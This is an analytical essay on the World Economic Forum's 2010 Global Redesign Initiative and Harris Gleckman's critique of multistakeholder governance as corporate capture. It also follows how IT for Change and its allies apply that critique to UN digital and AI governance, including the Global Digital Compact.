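# The World Economic Forum's Global Redesign Initiative and the critique of multistakeholder AI governance

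## What the World Economic Forum proposed in 2010

Between 2009 and 2011, the World Economic Forum ran the Global Redesign Initiative to gather proposals for reforming international cooperation. The Forum is the Geneva foundation that hosts the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Their common idea was that companies and civil society organisations (non-profits, unions, social movements and campaign groups) should share the work that governments do in bodies such as the United Nations. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, has argued that this would hand public decisions to corporations. Other critics make a similar case about artificial intelligence, particularly about the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital and AI cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024.

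Under multilateralism, the older way of running international affairs, governments make decisions together. In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote, so Tuvalu's vote formally counts as much as China's. In multistakeholder consultation, companies, campaigners and experts may give their views before the governments decide. Multistakeholder governance goes further by putting companies, civil society, governments and others in one body that itself sets policy, standards or programmes.

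The label "multistakeholder" covers very different bodies that have fairly little in common. In each, at least two classes of actor (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms, civil society) jointly manage something they regard as public, under procedural rules that give none of them full control over the others. The bodies differ in who takes part and how the rules divide authority. Members may have equal powers, as voters do, or different ones, as a parliament and a court do. A forum for discussion that makes no decisions is not governance in this sense, though its hosts may call it multistakeholder. So a general claim that such governance works, or that companies dominate it, means little unless it is clear which body it refers to.

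### The project and its councils

Klaus Schwab founded the Forum in 1971, and it has about 1,000 large international companies as members. The financial crisis of 2008 alarmed many of the people who attended its meetings in Davos. Trouble in the American housing market had spread through the world's banks, and no international body had stopped it. *Everybody's Business* (2010), the Forum's final report on the initiative, called for institutions that would look further ahead, include more people and reflect the shift in economic and political power between countries.

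Schwab launched the project in 2009. Richard Samans, one of the Forum's managing directors, ran it with a core team of about six, and Mark Malloch-Brown, a former UN deputy secretary-general, later joined as senior adviser. Schwab, Samans and Malloch-Brown wrote the report's introduction. *Generating New Ideas for Global Governance*, an insider's account that Matthias Catón published in 2011 after three years at the Forum, describes a rather practical start. In 2008 the Forum had set up a network of Global Agenda Councils, each with fifteen to twenty academics and practitioners from business, government and civil society. After a successful first year, the councils still lacked a definite task, and the initiative gave them one.

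The team left the choice of topics open but asked that each proposal address a problem of global cooperation, set out what someone should do and how, and have the reasonable agreement of the group behind it. In November 2009, about 700 members of 76 councils met in Dubai to work on drafts. Twenty of the proposals were presented at the Davos meeting in January 2010, for five minutes each. The finished report had 58 proposals and nine thematic chapters, and was about 600 pages long. The Forum presented it in Doha in May 2010 to 450 participants from 60 countries.

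Catón counts about 1,500 people who took part in some way, and he holds that their collaboration gave the proposals "weight and legitimacy". It certainly gave them weight, but the claim to legitimacy is harder to support because the Forum had assembled the experts and they answered to no electorate. The organisers seem to have recognised this problem, since they sought the endorsement of governments throughout. Qatar, Singapore and Switzerland became patrons of the initiative, and Tanzania joined later. Catón says these countries were chosen for their size, since they were respected in international affairs without being great powers.

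The report is a public document that names the people behind its proposals. It is unrelated to the conspiracy theories that cast the Forum as a secret world government.

### The argument for acting without everyone

The Forum's reasoning began with a complaint about states. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Agenda Council Reports 2010* (2010), the summary of the Dubai discussions, council members describe a widely held belief that governments organised by nation and region were "not up to the job" of managing a global economy after the crisis. Philippe Sands, the international lawyer who chaired the council on the international legal system, doubted whether a system that came of age early in the last century could still deliver solutions. He added that no agency anywhere was thinking systematically about how to strengthen it. (That is at least as good a reason to repair international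 law as to work around it.)

The complaint had some merit. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and then each country has to adopt it separately. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, a few weeks after the Dubai meeting, governments gave up on a binding agreement and settled for a voluntary accord.

Part of the report's reasoning was that governments can agree on a goal, but companies often have the money, technology and staff to reach it, and civil society groups often know the problem at first hand. If the firms that run a market see no reason to act on an intergovernmental decision, the decision may change very little. In the Carnegie Council's *WEF Proposes a Public-Private United "Nations"* (2013), Gleckman set out the report's resulting advice to the UN system in four parts: extend intergovernmental norms and legal frameworks, upgrade the mandate and capacity of intergovernmental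 institutions, bring outside expertise into policymaking, and bring outside resources into implementation. The first two would strengthen the multilateral system, although Gleckman found little in the body of the report that would put them into practice.

The Forum therefore concluded that where universal agreement was out of reach, "coalitions of the willing and able" should start work, and others could join later. Gleckman mentions the Kimberley Process as a precedent the Forum could draw on. African governments, mining and trading firms and campaign groups built this voluntary certification scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars out of international trade. Such a scheme is appealing because it can begin with those willing to take part, without waiting for every member of the UN to agree. But deadlock can return once the scheme is running, because the governments in the Kimberley Process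 decide by consensus and any one of them can block a change.

The strongest argument for the Forum's proposal is that delay can do harm. Pandemics and bank failures can spread before governments ratify a treaty, and a partial arrangement this year may spare people harm that a universal treaty in ten years would come too late to prevent. Critics of the proposal still need to answer this argument. But it supports acting quickly on aims that people already share. It is much weaker where the parties disagree about the aim, because the coalition that moves first also decides whose aim prevails. In his preface to the Dubai reports, Schwab writes of a "critical need to depoliticize international problems", and the case for the proposal depends heavily on whether that is possible. A shortage of vaccines may be mostly a problem of organisation, but who should pay for them is a political question however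 the work is organised.

The Forum also wanted a new description of the international system. Intergovernmental institutions and legal frameworks would remain "a core" component, but they would not be the only one and were "sometimes not the most crucial". The Forum offered this redefinition as a first step towards a different system, so it was plainly recommending change. The redefinition can also be read as a record of how things already stood in 2010. For instance, private bodies rather than a treaty organisation administered the internet's domain names.

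The idea draws on Schwab's theory of the firm. In a 1971 book on management in the engineering industry, he argued that managers should serve everyone with a stake in a company, including workers, customers, suppliers and the surrounding society, not only shareholders. The Redesign Initiative applied this theory to world affairs, with global problems in place of the company. The analogy is appealing but inexact. In a firm, stakeholder theory restrains business by requiring managers to consider more people's interests. Governments, however, already claim to act for all their citizens, so giving companies a seat in world politics adds a party whose owners and staff are already represented.

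Many of the 58 proposals were less sweeping than the introduction. One would have created free trade areas for sustainable energy products. Another called for a public-private partnership to manage civilian nuclear fuel and so reduce the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. Others involved the UN directly. The Forum suggested that companies and civil society hold parallel sessions during the annual meetings of the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the Food and Agriculture Organization, to help governments frame policies that these groups would take seriously.

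### Shared oversight in fragile states

The Global Agenda Council on Fragile States made a proposal that shows in detail what shared authority might look like. It appears in the council's *Global Agenda Council Report*, a draft of November 2009 that the US State Department released in 2017. The council defined fragile states as those whose public authorities do not provide basic goods such as security, predictable law and essential services. Many depend on foreign aid, which the council thought donors were handling badly. Donors in a hurry pay for services outside the state's own systems, which keeps those systems weak. The alternative, giving money straight to the government's budget, can leave donors with little control over how it is spent.

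The council proposed a "dual-oversight agency" in which the state and its external funders would share responsibility for the integrity of spending. The government would first accept a set of accountability standards and publish its revenues, procurement and licensing decisions, budgets and audits. Donors could pool their money in trust funds tied to those standards, with the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank as monitors. National programmes would then deliver services. A ministry would set the policy, the civil service and international representatives would monitor it together, and communities, private firms, non-profits and civil servants would carry it out. As the country became able to raise its own revenue, the donors' share of oversight would pass to its citizens, through bodies such as parliamentary committees. The council modelled its proposal on GEMAP, a programme in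 Liberia under which foreign experts countersigned government spending.

This is a real transfer of authority, since outsiders would hold part of a sovereign government's control over its own budget. But the outsiders are mainly aid donors and international lenders, who already had great power over such countries and used it less openly than the council wanted. Companies have a minor role, as contractors and as members of a possible consortium that would link investment to the accountability standards. The draft does not say which firms would qualify. Gleckman criticized that gap in another essay for the Carnegie Council, pointing out that mining and oil companies are often already part of the conflict. His objection to the design as it stood is fair, and a rule on conflicts of interest would partly address it.

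### From the report to the UN partnership

The initiative ended on schedule in mid-2011. The team spent its last year promoting the proposals to officials, including at symposia in Tokyo and Berlin that the Japanese and German foreign ministries helped to host. Catón describes these meetings at some length but names no proposal that a government or a UN body adopted. The councils continued after the project ended. Gleckman counted 80 in 2013, and a successor to the council on fragile states ran from 2012 to 2014. The World Economic Forum's *Global Agenda Council on Fragile States and Conflict Prevention 2012-2014* (2014), which summarizes the successor's work, also describes fragile states as possible emerging markets, rich in minerals and energy.

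On 13 June 2019, nine years after the report, the Forum and the UN signed a Strategic Partnership Framework in New York. Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, and Børge Brende, the Forum's president, signed it while Schwab and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, watched (IPS, 2019). The framework was meant to speed up work on the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members had adopted in 2015 for completion by 2030 and on which they had fallen badly behind. According to the Forum's release (World Economic Forum, 2019), the partners would cooperate on finance for the goals, climate change, health, gender equality, education and "digital cooperation", which included work on standards for digital governance. UN leaders would use the Forum's platforms, and the two sides would review the results every year.

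Guterres defended the agreement as "rooted in UN norms and values" and called the private sector's role in the work invaluable. Stephen Browne, who had spent more than thirty years in the UN development system, told IPS that the UN entered such partnerships as though they were desirable in themselves, without working out what benefit they had brought. He did credit earlier partnerships with making companies more interested in the UN's aims.

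Civil society groups organised against the agreement within months. Common Dreams (2019) reported in late September that more than 200 groups had come out against it, and their open letter later had more than 400 signatories. The Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and campaign group in Amsterdam, published the letter. The signatories asked Guterres to end the partnership, which they called a form of corporate capture, meaning that a public decision process serves the companies it should govern. They warned that corporate leaders would become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments. They quoted the 2010 report's sentence about intergovernmental institutions as evidence that the Forum wanted multistakeholder bodies to replace multilateral ones in practice. They wanted the UN to consult publicly with the communities most affected by its decisions instead, and to adopt system-wide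 rules against conflicts of interest.

The letter's argument about access is better supported than its argument about replacement. Nothing in the Forum's release gives a company a vote or a seat in a UN body, so the partnership falls short of multistakeholder governance as defined above. But it does give the Forum a standing relationship with senior UN officials on subjects where its member companies have a great deal at stake. Few campaign groups have anything comparable. An adviser with such access can shape a decision well before any government votes on it, particularly in a field such as digital standards, where many governments have little expertise.

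By then the Forum was also setting up its own AI bodies. In May 2019, about two weeks before the signing in New York, it convened a Global AI Council co-chaired by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In June 2023, as companies rushed to adopt chatbots and image generators, it launched the AI Governance Alliance, in which AI developers and other firms worked with governments, universities and civil society groups on safe systems, responsible use and regulation. Like the councils of 2009, these bodies could publish advice but could not require anyone to follow it, so their influence on public rules depended on whether governments adopted it.

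## Harris Gleckman's case that multistakeholder governance is corporate capture

Harris Gleckman did policy research on multinational companies for about thirty years, partly as a UN official. He headed the environmental unit of the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations and later the New York office of UNCTAD, the UN body for trade and development. Governments created the Centre after Chile's president, Salvador Allende, told the General Assembly in 1972 that multinational companies answered to no parliament. Its staff worked for years on a code of conduct for these companies, but governments never adopted one, and the Centre closed in 1992. That year, the UN began inviting companies to speak directly to governments at its conferences.

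In his book *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy: A Global Challenge* (2018) and a series of essays, Gleckman argues that multistakeholder governance lets companies take over public decisions while they appear to share them. After the book came out, he told The Real News, a video news outlet, that he had learned of the Forum's 2010 report through a chance remark by a former colleague. He writes as a campaigner as well as a scholar. Several of the essays were published with TNI, which also published the 2019 open letter. Friends of the Earth International and the Transnational Institute (2022) list IT for Change as a member of the working group behind one of them.

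### The steps of the argument

Gleckman's argument starts from the difference between consultation and governance. In *Multi-stakeholder Governance* (2016), he complains that loose use of the word "multistakeholder" blurs the two. His example of consultation is the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, where governments gave nine groups, including women, farmers, trade unions and business, an official way to present their views. He objects when such groups go on to govern.

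The convenor has most of the power over who sits on a multistakeholder governing body. This may be a company, a foundation or a UN official with a project. The convenor usually invites the other members one at a time and tends to leave out people who are likely to object. These members then appear in public as representatives of "civil society" or "developing countries", though their own organisations seldom chose them for the task and may never hear back from them. Gleckman told The Real News that an uninvited group has no public hearing to attend and no court to appeal to. People who object to a national law have both, at least in a democracy.

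Companies also bring more money, more technical staff and more power to carry out or obstruct whatever the group decides. The UN has a similar imbalance between large and small states, but over several decades it has developed rules that partly offset it. In *Multistakeholderism*, Gleckman (2023) finds that multistakeholder bodies have no such shared rules for making decisions, publishing agendas and accounts, or declaring conflicts of interest. The international rules on state responsibility and liability also do not bind their non-state members.

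Membership in a multistakeholder group is voluntary, so a firm can leave when the work is no longer profitable. A government can leave too, but it keeps its legal duties, and its citizens will still expect it to deal with the problem. Gleckman concludes that these groups agree to whatever keeps the companies from leaving, and so pursue only the profitable part of a public goal.

He stresses that the Forum's plan doesn't need a vote by any government, a feature he calls "ingenious and disturbing". States could have refused a proposal to amend the UN Charter, but a coalition of the willing can act without their permission, and UN bodies can defer to it or approve it afterwards. For example, the General Assembly never voted on the UN's 2019 partnership with the Forum.

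But governments can still stop such a change when they notice it. In 2021 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a "multi-stakeholder" Summit of the Future for September 2023. Leaders of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, told him that the General Assembly should lead any such planning. By Gleckman's own account, UN officials then began to call the summit multilateral, and it was postponed to September 2024. Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact there.

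Most of these steps hold for many bodies, but they show only that companies have the means to capture a decision. Whether they succeed depends on the body. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, reserves five board seats for developing countries, five for donor governments and two for the vaccine industry. The comparison with the UN is also rather generous to governments. Gleckman grants that the principle of one country, one vote has "significant exceptions", and that citizens of authoritarian countries do not have the democratic rights he describes. Many UN members are authoritarian, and their people have little more say over their ambassador than over a company's delegate.

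In 2016 Gleckman turned his argument into eight questions to ask of any multistakeholder body. He asks which kinds of group belong, who picks the organisations that represent each group, and what record should disqualify an organisation, noting that multinationals routinely vet their own suppliers. He also asks who defines the problem, how the body offsets the advantages of its richer members, where its funds come from and go, how it makes decisions, and what its members must do afterwards. These questions are probably the most useful part of his work, because people who reject his conclusion can still use them and a well-designed body could answer all eight.

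### The six harms

Gleckman's 2023 paper for TNI and the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, describes six harms to the UN system and to those countries in particular, including a loss of sovereignty when a company executive sits as the equal of an ambassador. Bodies that no group of governments authorised take over the work of global governance, and trust in the UN falls because they rarely meet in public or report on what they do. Rich countries can excuse missing their target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid by pointing to the trillions that companies might supply instead. Policy also narrows to what is compatible with profit.

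The sixth harm is to diplomatic language, because "stakeholder" covers citizens, ministries and oil companies alike. In the 39-page statement from a 2022 UN forum, Gleckman counted 22 uses of "stakeholder" and three of "citizen". In an earlier commentary, *Where Is the Debate About Democracy and Multi-stakeholder Governance?*, Gleckman (2020) called multistakeholderism a "linguistic cloak" for a corporate role in setting policy. His claim about aid would be the easiest of the six to test, but he gives no figures showing that aid fell as multistakeholder bodies spread, and most rich countries were missing the aid target long before 2010.

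In his discussion of sovereignty, Gleckman lists artificial intelligence with nanotechnology, gene splicing and drones as fields whose leading firms govern "their" sector with little or no state involvement. He warns against copying the way the internet is governed, in which, he says, governments have only an advisory role. His description of firms governing themselves was fair for the leading American AI developers in 2023, which largely decided for themselves how to test their systems and when to release them. But it describes companies governing alone, and a multistakeholder body would at least include other parties. His point supports public regulation of AI, but it doesn't show that multistakeholder bodies caused the lack of state involvement.

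### COVAX

COVAX was the international scheme for buying Covid-19 vaccines and sharing them among countries. Its founders were Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI, a coalition launched at Davos in 2017 to fund vaccine development. In his March 2021 report *COVAX*, Gleckman looked at who controlled the scheme. The board chairs of Gavi and CEPI led its top coordinating body. Two drug industry federations and one aid charity had seats on that body, but patients' groups and the countries due to receive the vaccines had none. Yet governments had supplied 78.6% of the direct donations for poorer countries, and companies 1.2%. Public agencies also lent staff, including 51 people from WHO and 50 from UNICEF in two of the scheme's expert groups.

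COVAX aimed to pay for vaccinating 20% of the population in 92 poorer countries. At the time, epidemiologists thought at least 60% to 70% of people needed immunity to stop the spread of COVID-19. Gleckman warned that COVAX might miss even its 20% target, and that the UN would then face the complaints.

Gleckman was right to expect a shortfall. By late November 2021, more than 73% of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than 6% in low-income countries, according to the medical charity MSF (2021). COVAX delivered about 1.2 billion of a planned 2 billion doses, according to Nunes (2025) in *I Think From the Beginning the Ambitions Were Compromised*. The poorest countries benefited disproportionately, but not enough to correct the inequality.

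The causes are harder to attribute to the scheme's structure. MSF blamed COVAX's own shortcomings in part, but also political realities and the way the world develops medicines. Rich governments had bought up much of the early supply directly from manufacturers, and a scheme run by WHO would have had to compete with the same buyers. Gleckman himself cited this "vaccine nationalism" as a likely reason for failure. His alternative included a waiver of intellectual property rules at the World Trade Organization, which several rich governments opposed.

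His charge of capture is also most plausible on the waiver, since COVAX did not endorse it and the drug industry had seats on its top body. Governments paid for most of COVAX but accepted very little control over it. This was a different fault from capture, a serious failure of accountability that governments helped to create.

### The Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process, the diamond certification scheme, fits the argument less well. Gleckman writes that its main civil society members withdrew three years after its founding because companies and mining states were not applying their own rules. But Global Witness, the campaign group that first exposed the trade in conflict diamonds in 1998, left in December 2011, nearly nine years after the launch, and a coalition of other civil society groups stayed. Its main complaint was about Zimbabwe, where the army had seized the Marange diamond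 fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners. The scheme had recently authorised exports from two companies operating there. Global Witness also criticised the industry, but it called the scheme "government-led" and said most of the governments running it had no interest in reform.

The argument since then has largely been about what counts as a conflict diamond. The current definition, as IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* explains, covers stones that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments. It leaves out violence by a government's own forces. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that members again failed to agree on a wider definition at a meeting in New Delhi that closed on 4 December 2026, even though the industry's association had asked for an immediate decision. After an earlier attempt failed, Jaff Bamenjo, who coordinates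 the civil society coalition, said in IDEX Online's *Sunk* that African countries, Russia and their allies would not accept a definition that included state forces.

So the diamond industry was asking for a change that governments blocked, which is nearly the opposite of corporate capture. A wider definition would not necessarily cover state forces, since African producers had proposed one that left them out. The scheme is also an odd example of multistakeholder governance by Gleckman's own standard. It is closer to consultation, because governments take the decisions, the civil society coalition attends as an observer, and the General Assembly endorsed the arrangement.

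One of his criticisms does hold up. In Carnegie Council's *Multi-stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism* (2013), he pointed out that the Kimberley Process replaced Global Witness's term "blood diamonds" with the milder "conflict diamonds". Controlling how a problem is defined can matter more than any later vote. The Kimberley Process's 2003 wording has kept killings by a national army outside the scheme for more than twenty years.

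### Sustainable Energy for All

Gleckman's account of Sustainable Energy for All has the order of events wrong. In 2015 UN members adopted a goal of "affordable, reliable, sustainable and modern energy for all". Gleckman says that shortly afterwards Ban Ki-moon, then secretary-general, hosted a new multistakeholder body that deleted "affordable" from its terms of reference. But Ban had launched the initiative four years earlier. His September 2011 speech, in the United Nations' *Time Has Come to Make Changes in Energy* (2011), gave it three aims for 2030: universal access to modern energy services, doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency, and doubling the share of renewable energy. The initiative had these aims before the 2015 goal existed, so it could not have dropped a word from that goal. It became independent of the UN in 2016, and SEforALL's *Strategic Plan 2024-2026* (2023)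 quotes the goal with "affordable" included.

The corrected history still gives Gleckman's case some support. *Sustainable Energy for All* (Ban, 2011), a vision statement published two months after the initiative's launch, described clean energy as increasingly affordable but did not make a low price one of the objectives. Charles Holliday, the chairman of Bank of America, was one of the two leaders of the group behind the initiative. Governments added affordability to the goal.

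SEforALL's *History* also claims that UN members adopted the initiative's three objectives as the targets of the 2015 goal. Organisations tend to overstate their own influence, but if this is roughly right, a group co-led by a banker helped to shape a UN goal before governments voted on it. That would be better evidence for Gleckman's view than the deleted word, although governments had the final say and used it to add the condition he cares about.

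### How far business and public need overlap

Gleckman uses two imaginary circles to test the claim that companies can profit by meeting public goals. One contains everything multinational companies do in a sector, and the other contains everything needed to meet a global goal. If the circles overlap by only 5%, he says, promises that everybody will win are clearly overblown. If they overlap by 25%, three-quarters of the need goes unmet and three-quarters of the business activity is likely to work against the goal.

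These figures are illustrative, since he did not measure any sector. They also assume that the circles are the same size. Suppose that meeting a goal takes 100 units of work and that companies in the sector do 400 units, of which 100 serve the goal. The overlap is then only a quarter of the companies' work, but it meets the whole goal. If the goal instead took 400 units and the companies did 100, they could devote all their work to it and still leave three-quarters of it undone.

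The bigger mistake is that Gleckman doesn't show that the business activity outside the overlap does harm. He could show this for an oil company that joins a climate body, but a drug company's hay fever tablets neither control malaria nor spread it. The overlap can also change. COVAX made producing vaccines for it a safer investment by offering manufacturers volume guarantees, which are promises to buy a certain quantity. Still, the exercise is a good check on vague promises, because people who say that business can meet a public goal should be able to say how much of it business can meet and who will pay for the rest.

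### From rules to exclusion

Gleckman offered four remedies in 2016. Governments could outlaw multinationals' involvement in global policymaking. They could rebuild the UN so that its economic, social and environmental decisions bind states as Security Council decisions do. They could replace it with a new institution in which companies and civil society hold recognised power alongside governments. Or they could adopt a convention with rules for multistakeholder bodies as an adjunct to the UN. Either of the last two would legalise and regulate such bodies. In his interview with The Real News, he was still open to a world system with four chambers, for governments, corporations, civil society and members elected by the global public.

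By 2023 Gleckman's position had hardened, and he wrote that multistakeholderism "should not be a part of the next phase of global governance". Yet many of his practical proposals in the same paper depend on multistakeholder bodies continuing. He would require them to register their members, terms of reference and accounts, and to apply for approval before working with the UN. Those that failed to register properly would lose the use of the UN's name and logo.

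He may intend these steps as interim defences, but his evidence supports them better than it supports abolition. Rules can correct secret agendas, undeclared payments and hand-picked members. The case for abolition needs the stronger premise that no set of rules could stop a company with a seat from skewing the decision, and neither COVAX nor the Kimberley Process establishes that.

Gleckman's model for exclusion is Article 5.3 of the 2003 WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which he reads as keeping tobacco firms out of government discussions of tobacco. The case for excluding them is strong. Health ministries want people to smoke less, the firms lose money when people do, and the ministries don't need the firms to explain the effects of smoking.

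AI differs on both counts. Most governments want their economies to use more of it, and a few companies hold much of the knowledge that regulators need. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) notes that the US and China dominate the most advanced development, and that neither has shown much willingness to open its laboratories to an international body. At a United Nations meeting in 2026, one speaker warned that the countries and companies with the most computing capacity also have more influence over which risks researchers measure and which benchmarks they accept. If governments shut the companies out, they may not understand what they are regulating. But if the companies had a seat on the deciding body, they would have a vote in addition to their existing control of much of the evidence.

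Gleckman's distinction between consultation and governance suggests an arrangement better than either. Governments could require companies to hand over test results, answer questions and admit inspectors, without giving them any part in the decision. International nuclear inspectors work roughly this way, visiting power plants whose operators have no seat on the agency's board. According to PassBlue, such an agency looked politically impossible in 1953, when Washington and Moscow held most of the technology, but it was operating four years later. It needed the consent of both governments, and an AI inspectorate would need the same from Washington and Beijing.

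## How IT for Change and its allies apply the critique to digital and AI governance

IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru that works on digital technology and global justice, makes a case much like Gleckman's in UN negotiations on the internet and AI. It usually campaigns through coalitions. The Just Net Coalition is an international network founded in Delhi in 2014. That November, it refused to join an internet governance project that the World Economic Forum had launched with ICANN, which runs the internet's names and addresses. The Global Digital Justice Forum brings together development organisations, trade unions, feminist groups and digital rights networks. IT for Change is its secretariat (IT for Change, *Global Digital Justice Forum*), and TNI is a member.

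IT for Change is linked to Gleckman through the People's Working Group on Multistakeholderism, to which it and TNI both belong. *The Great Takeover* (Manahan and Kumar, 2021) is the group's survey of multistakeholder bodies in five fields. It uses Gleckman's definition of multistakeholderism, and its acknowledgements include him and Anita Gurumurthy, who heads IT for Change. Manahan and Kumar are less absolute than Gleckman is in his later work. They accept that a multistakeholder process can be democratic if the participants share information, negotiate in good faith and have enough power to resist an outcome that would harm them, but they think existing bodies rarely meet these conditions.

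### The promise of 2005

IT for Change relies heavily on a promise that governments made at WSIS, the UN summit on the information society held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit called for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting held since 2006 where governments, companies, campaigners and engineers discuss policy but make no decisions. It separately called for enhanced cooperation, a process for governments to settle international public policy on the internet.

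The Tunis text said that governments should act "on an equal footing", meaning as equals of one another, at a time when the United States had special authority over ICANN. The phrase now more often describes companies sitting as the equals of governments, which IT for Change opposes.

Enhanced cooperation never started. Two working groups under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development tried to agree on a form for it, and the second gave up in 2018. In an April 2024 commentary for the South Centre, Gurumurthy and three colleagues blame the United States and its digital companies. They say the US government blocked progress by insisting that enhanced cooperation be worked out at the IGF, although WSIS had limited the IGF to dialogue.

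The United States benefited from the delay. It gave up its direct oversight of ICANN in 2016, but ICANN is still an American corporation under American law. Yet developing countries have a majority in the UN General Assembly and could have voted to create a new body without American consent. They probably held back because a body that the United States and its allies ignored would have achieved little. UN talks on the internet have mostly relied on consensus instead, which lets a determined minority of governments block a decision even when no companies take part.

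### The letter against a "Big Tech" body

In 2018 Guterres appointed a panel on digital cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. His 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* built on the panel's report and proposed a "strategic and empowered" high-level multistakeholder body attached to the IGF. This body would address urgent issues, follow up on the IGF's discussions and pass policy recommendations to the institutions that make decisions.

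On 8 March 2021 the Just Net Coalition, IT for Change, TNI and other groups wrote to Guterres asking him to drop the plan. By the next day, more than 170 groups had endorsed their letter. The full text, in ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance*, begins with the gap that enhanced cooperation left. The signatories argued that, with no intergovernmental body for digital policy, governments would come to treat the new body's recommendations as global norms. They pointed out that an earlier UN working group had considered and rejected similar powers for the IGF.

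They also connected the plan to the World Economic Forum's 2010 report. They read the report as proposing multistakeholder bodies first for problems with "an online dimension", and then for nearly everything as more problems acquired one. The plan does resemble the report, but that doesn't show that Guterres's staff took the idea from it.

The letter's objection to private funding goes further than its evidence. The signatories said that the body would rely largely on corporate money and that the main proposal suggested linking seats to funding. In support, an annex quotes a working group of the IGF's advisory committee, which thought senior members would "probably" have more incentive to fund the IGF's secretariat, "without making this a requirement at all". The group hoped for donations but did not make seats conditional on them. The UN panel had also wanted governments to contribute. Still,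 a policy body whose members are its likely donors has an obvious conflict of interest, and the signatories were right to raise it before anyone took a seat.

Guterres went ahead with a reduced version in 2022, appointing an IGF Leadership Panel chaired by Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who was then a vice president of Google. The panel gives strategic advice, promotes the IGF and helps it raise money, but it cannot make policy. It has not become the supreme digital policy body the signatories feared.

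### From policy brief to Compact

Guterres had a second and larger project, the Global Digital Compact. He originally intended the UN, governments, companies and civil society to prepare it together for the Summit of the Future, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. IT for Change wanted governments to make the decisions and set ambitious goals. In their 2023 *Global Digital Compact*, Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, IT for Change's deputy director, asked for a treaty process on digital human rights, a new UN agency for frontier technologies, public money for digital infrastructure in poorer countries and international control of ICANN. That April, the Global Digital Justice Forum urged governments to reject the "equal footing" model outright.

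Guterres's policy brief of May 2023 instead proposed a Digital Cooperation Forum where states, companies and civil society would review progress on the Compact. It cited as precedents the Kimberley Process and the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which unions and employers vote alongside governments.

In its reply in the online magazine Bot Populi, IT for Change explained why the ILO was a poor comparison. The ILO has rules for who may speak for workers and employers, and member states nominate those delegates. The brief had no rule for who would speak for civil society or business. It promised a place for small firms, but this would not stop the largest ones from setting the agenda. This was IT for Change's most useful criticism of the brief because it concerned a specific fault that a drafter could correct.

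The Digital Cooperation Forum does not appear in the adopted Compact. IT for Change can take only part of the credit, since many of the internet's technical organisations also disliked the idea. They worried more about governments than companies gaining power over the internet.

When the first full draft appeared in April 2024, the South Centre commentary welcomed its proposals for a UN scientific panel on AI and an advisory service on digital human rights. It objected that the draft would have poorer countries adapt existing AI models to local data but included no plan to help them build their own. The United States and China accounted for about 90% of the market value of the world's largest digital platforms. The draft also did not require states to prevent their companies from violating human rights abroad.

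Another objection was that the draft dealt with data and AI separately from internet governance. This matters because the 2005 promise covers public policy issues "pertaining to the Internet". If AI is one of those issues, governments are already obliged to set up a process for making rules on it together, but if it is a new subject, they can start again with whatever arrangement they like.

Later drafts changed little on this point. In August 2024, Merrin Muhammed Ashraf of IT for Change told the negotiators that the third revision was "sidestepping the WSIS mandate". This was one of five gaps listed in IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024). The fourth revision mentioned enhanced cooperation but gave governments no task for carrying it out. Another Bot Populi essay called this approach "laissez-faire multistakeholderism", the belief that a public-interest consensus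 will emerge if enough parties talk. It warned that the draft did not settle who could represent whom in the new data and AI bodies, so large technology companies could simply claim a place.

In the Compact they adopted in September 2024, governments promise to work with companies, civil society and others "within their respective roles and responsibilities", a phrase from WSIS that leaves the roles undefined. The governments call on technology companies to respect human rights and remedy abuses, but set no penalty for those that don't. On AI, they agreed to create the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders".

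The critics got some of what they wanted. The Compact describes the problem in their terms, acknowledging that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". It also created a UN working group on data governance. But it included no treaty process, no new agency, no change to ICANN and no tax on digital companies to pay for infrastructure. Governments avoided nearly everything that would bind a company or cost a rich country money.

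Even so, in a 2025 interview with Bot Populi, Chami called the Compact one of the biggest positive developments in the field because governments had finally accepted that data and AI governance needed institutions. She described the working group on data as a "golden opportunity". Her change of tone is reasonable, since even a weak text that recognises a subject gives campaigners something to build on in the next negotiation, which was only months away.

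### Chami's case against "equal footing"

In the same interview, Chami responded to the common charge that critics of multistakeholder governance want secret talks between governments. She said that civil society should be in the room and that governments should hear it, but that participants did not all need an equal footing. Like Gleckman, she essentially prefers consulting stakeholders to having them govern. She added that in digital policy it was no longer clear who represented whom.

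She also conceded that corporate power, disguised as civil society or philanthropy, still got into the WHO tobacco convention process. This complicates Gleckman's case for excluding companies on that model. If she is right, governments that take away companies' seats also need to know who funds the groups that remain.

She values the IGF as a place to talk, but she also complained that dialogue never turns into rules and that the forum's defenders never explain how it would. As a result, she said, the world has "no rules for digital policy at a global level". That claim is too strong, because in December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention that governments had negotiated among themselves. The IGF's existence therefore does not prevent states from making binding rules.

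The cybercrime convention is also a problem for those who would leave decisions to governments, because many human rights groups opposed it as a licence for surveillance. Helani Galpaya, head of the research organisation LIRNEasia, raised a similar problem at a 2023 session that the Global Digital Justice Forum co-organised. According to the Internet Governance Forum's report, she said the multilateral system had failed to hold its own member states accountable for draconian digital laws.

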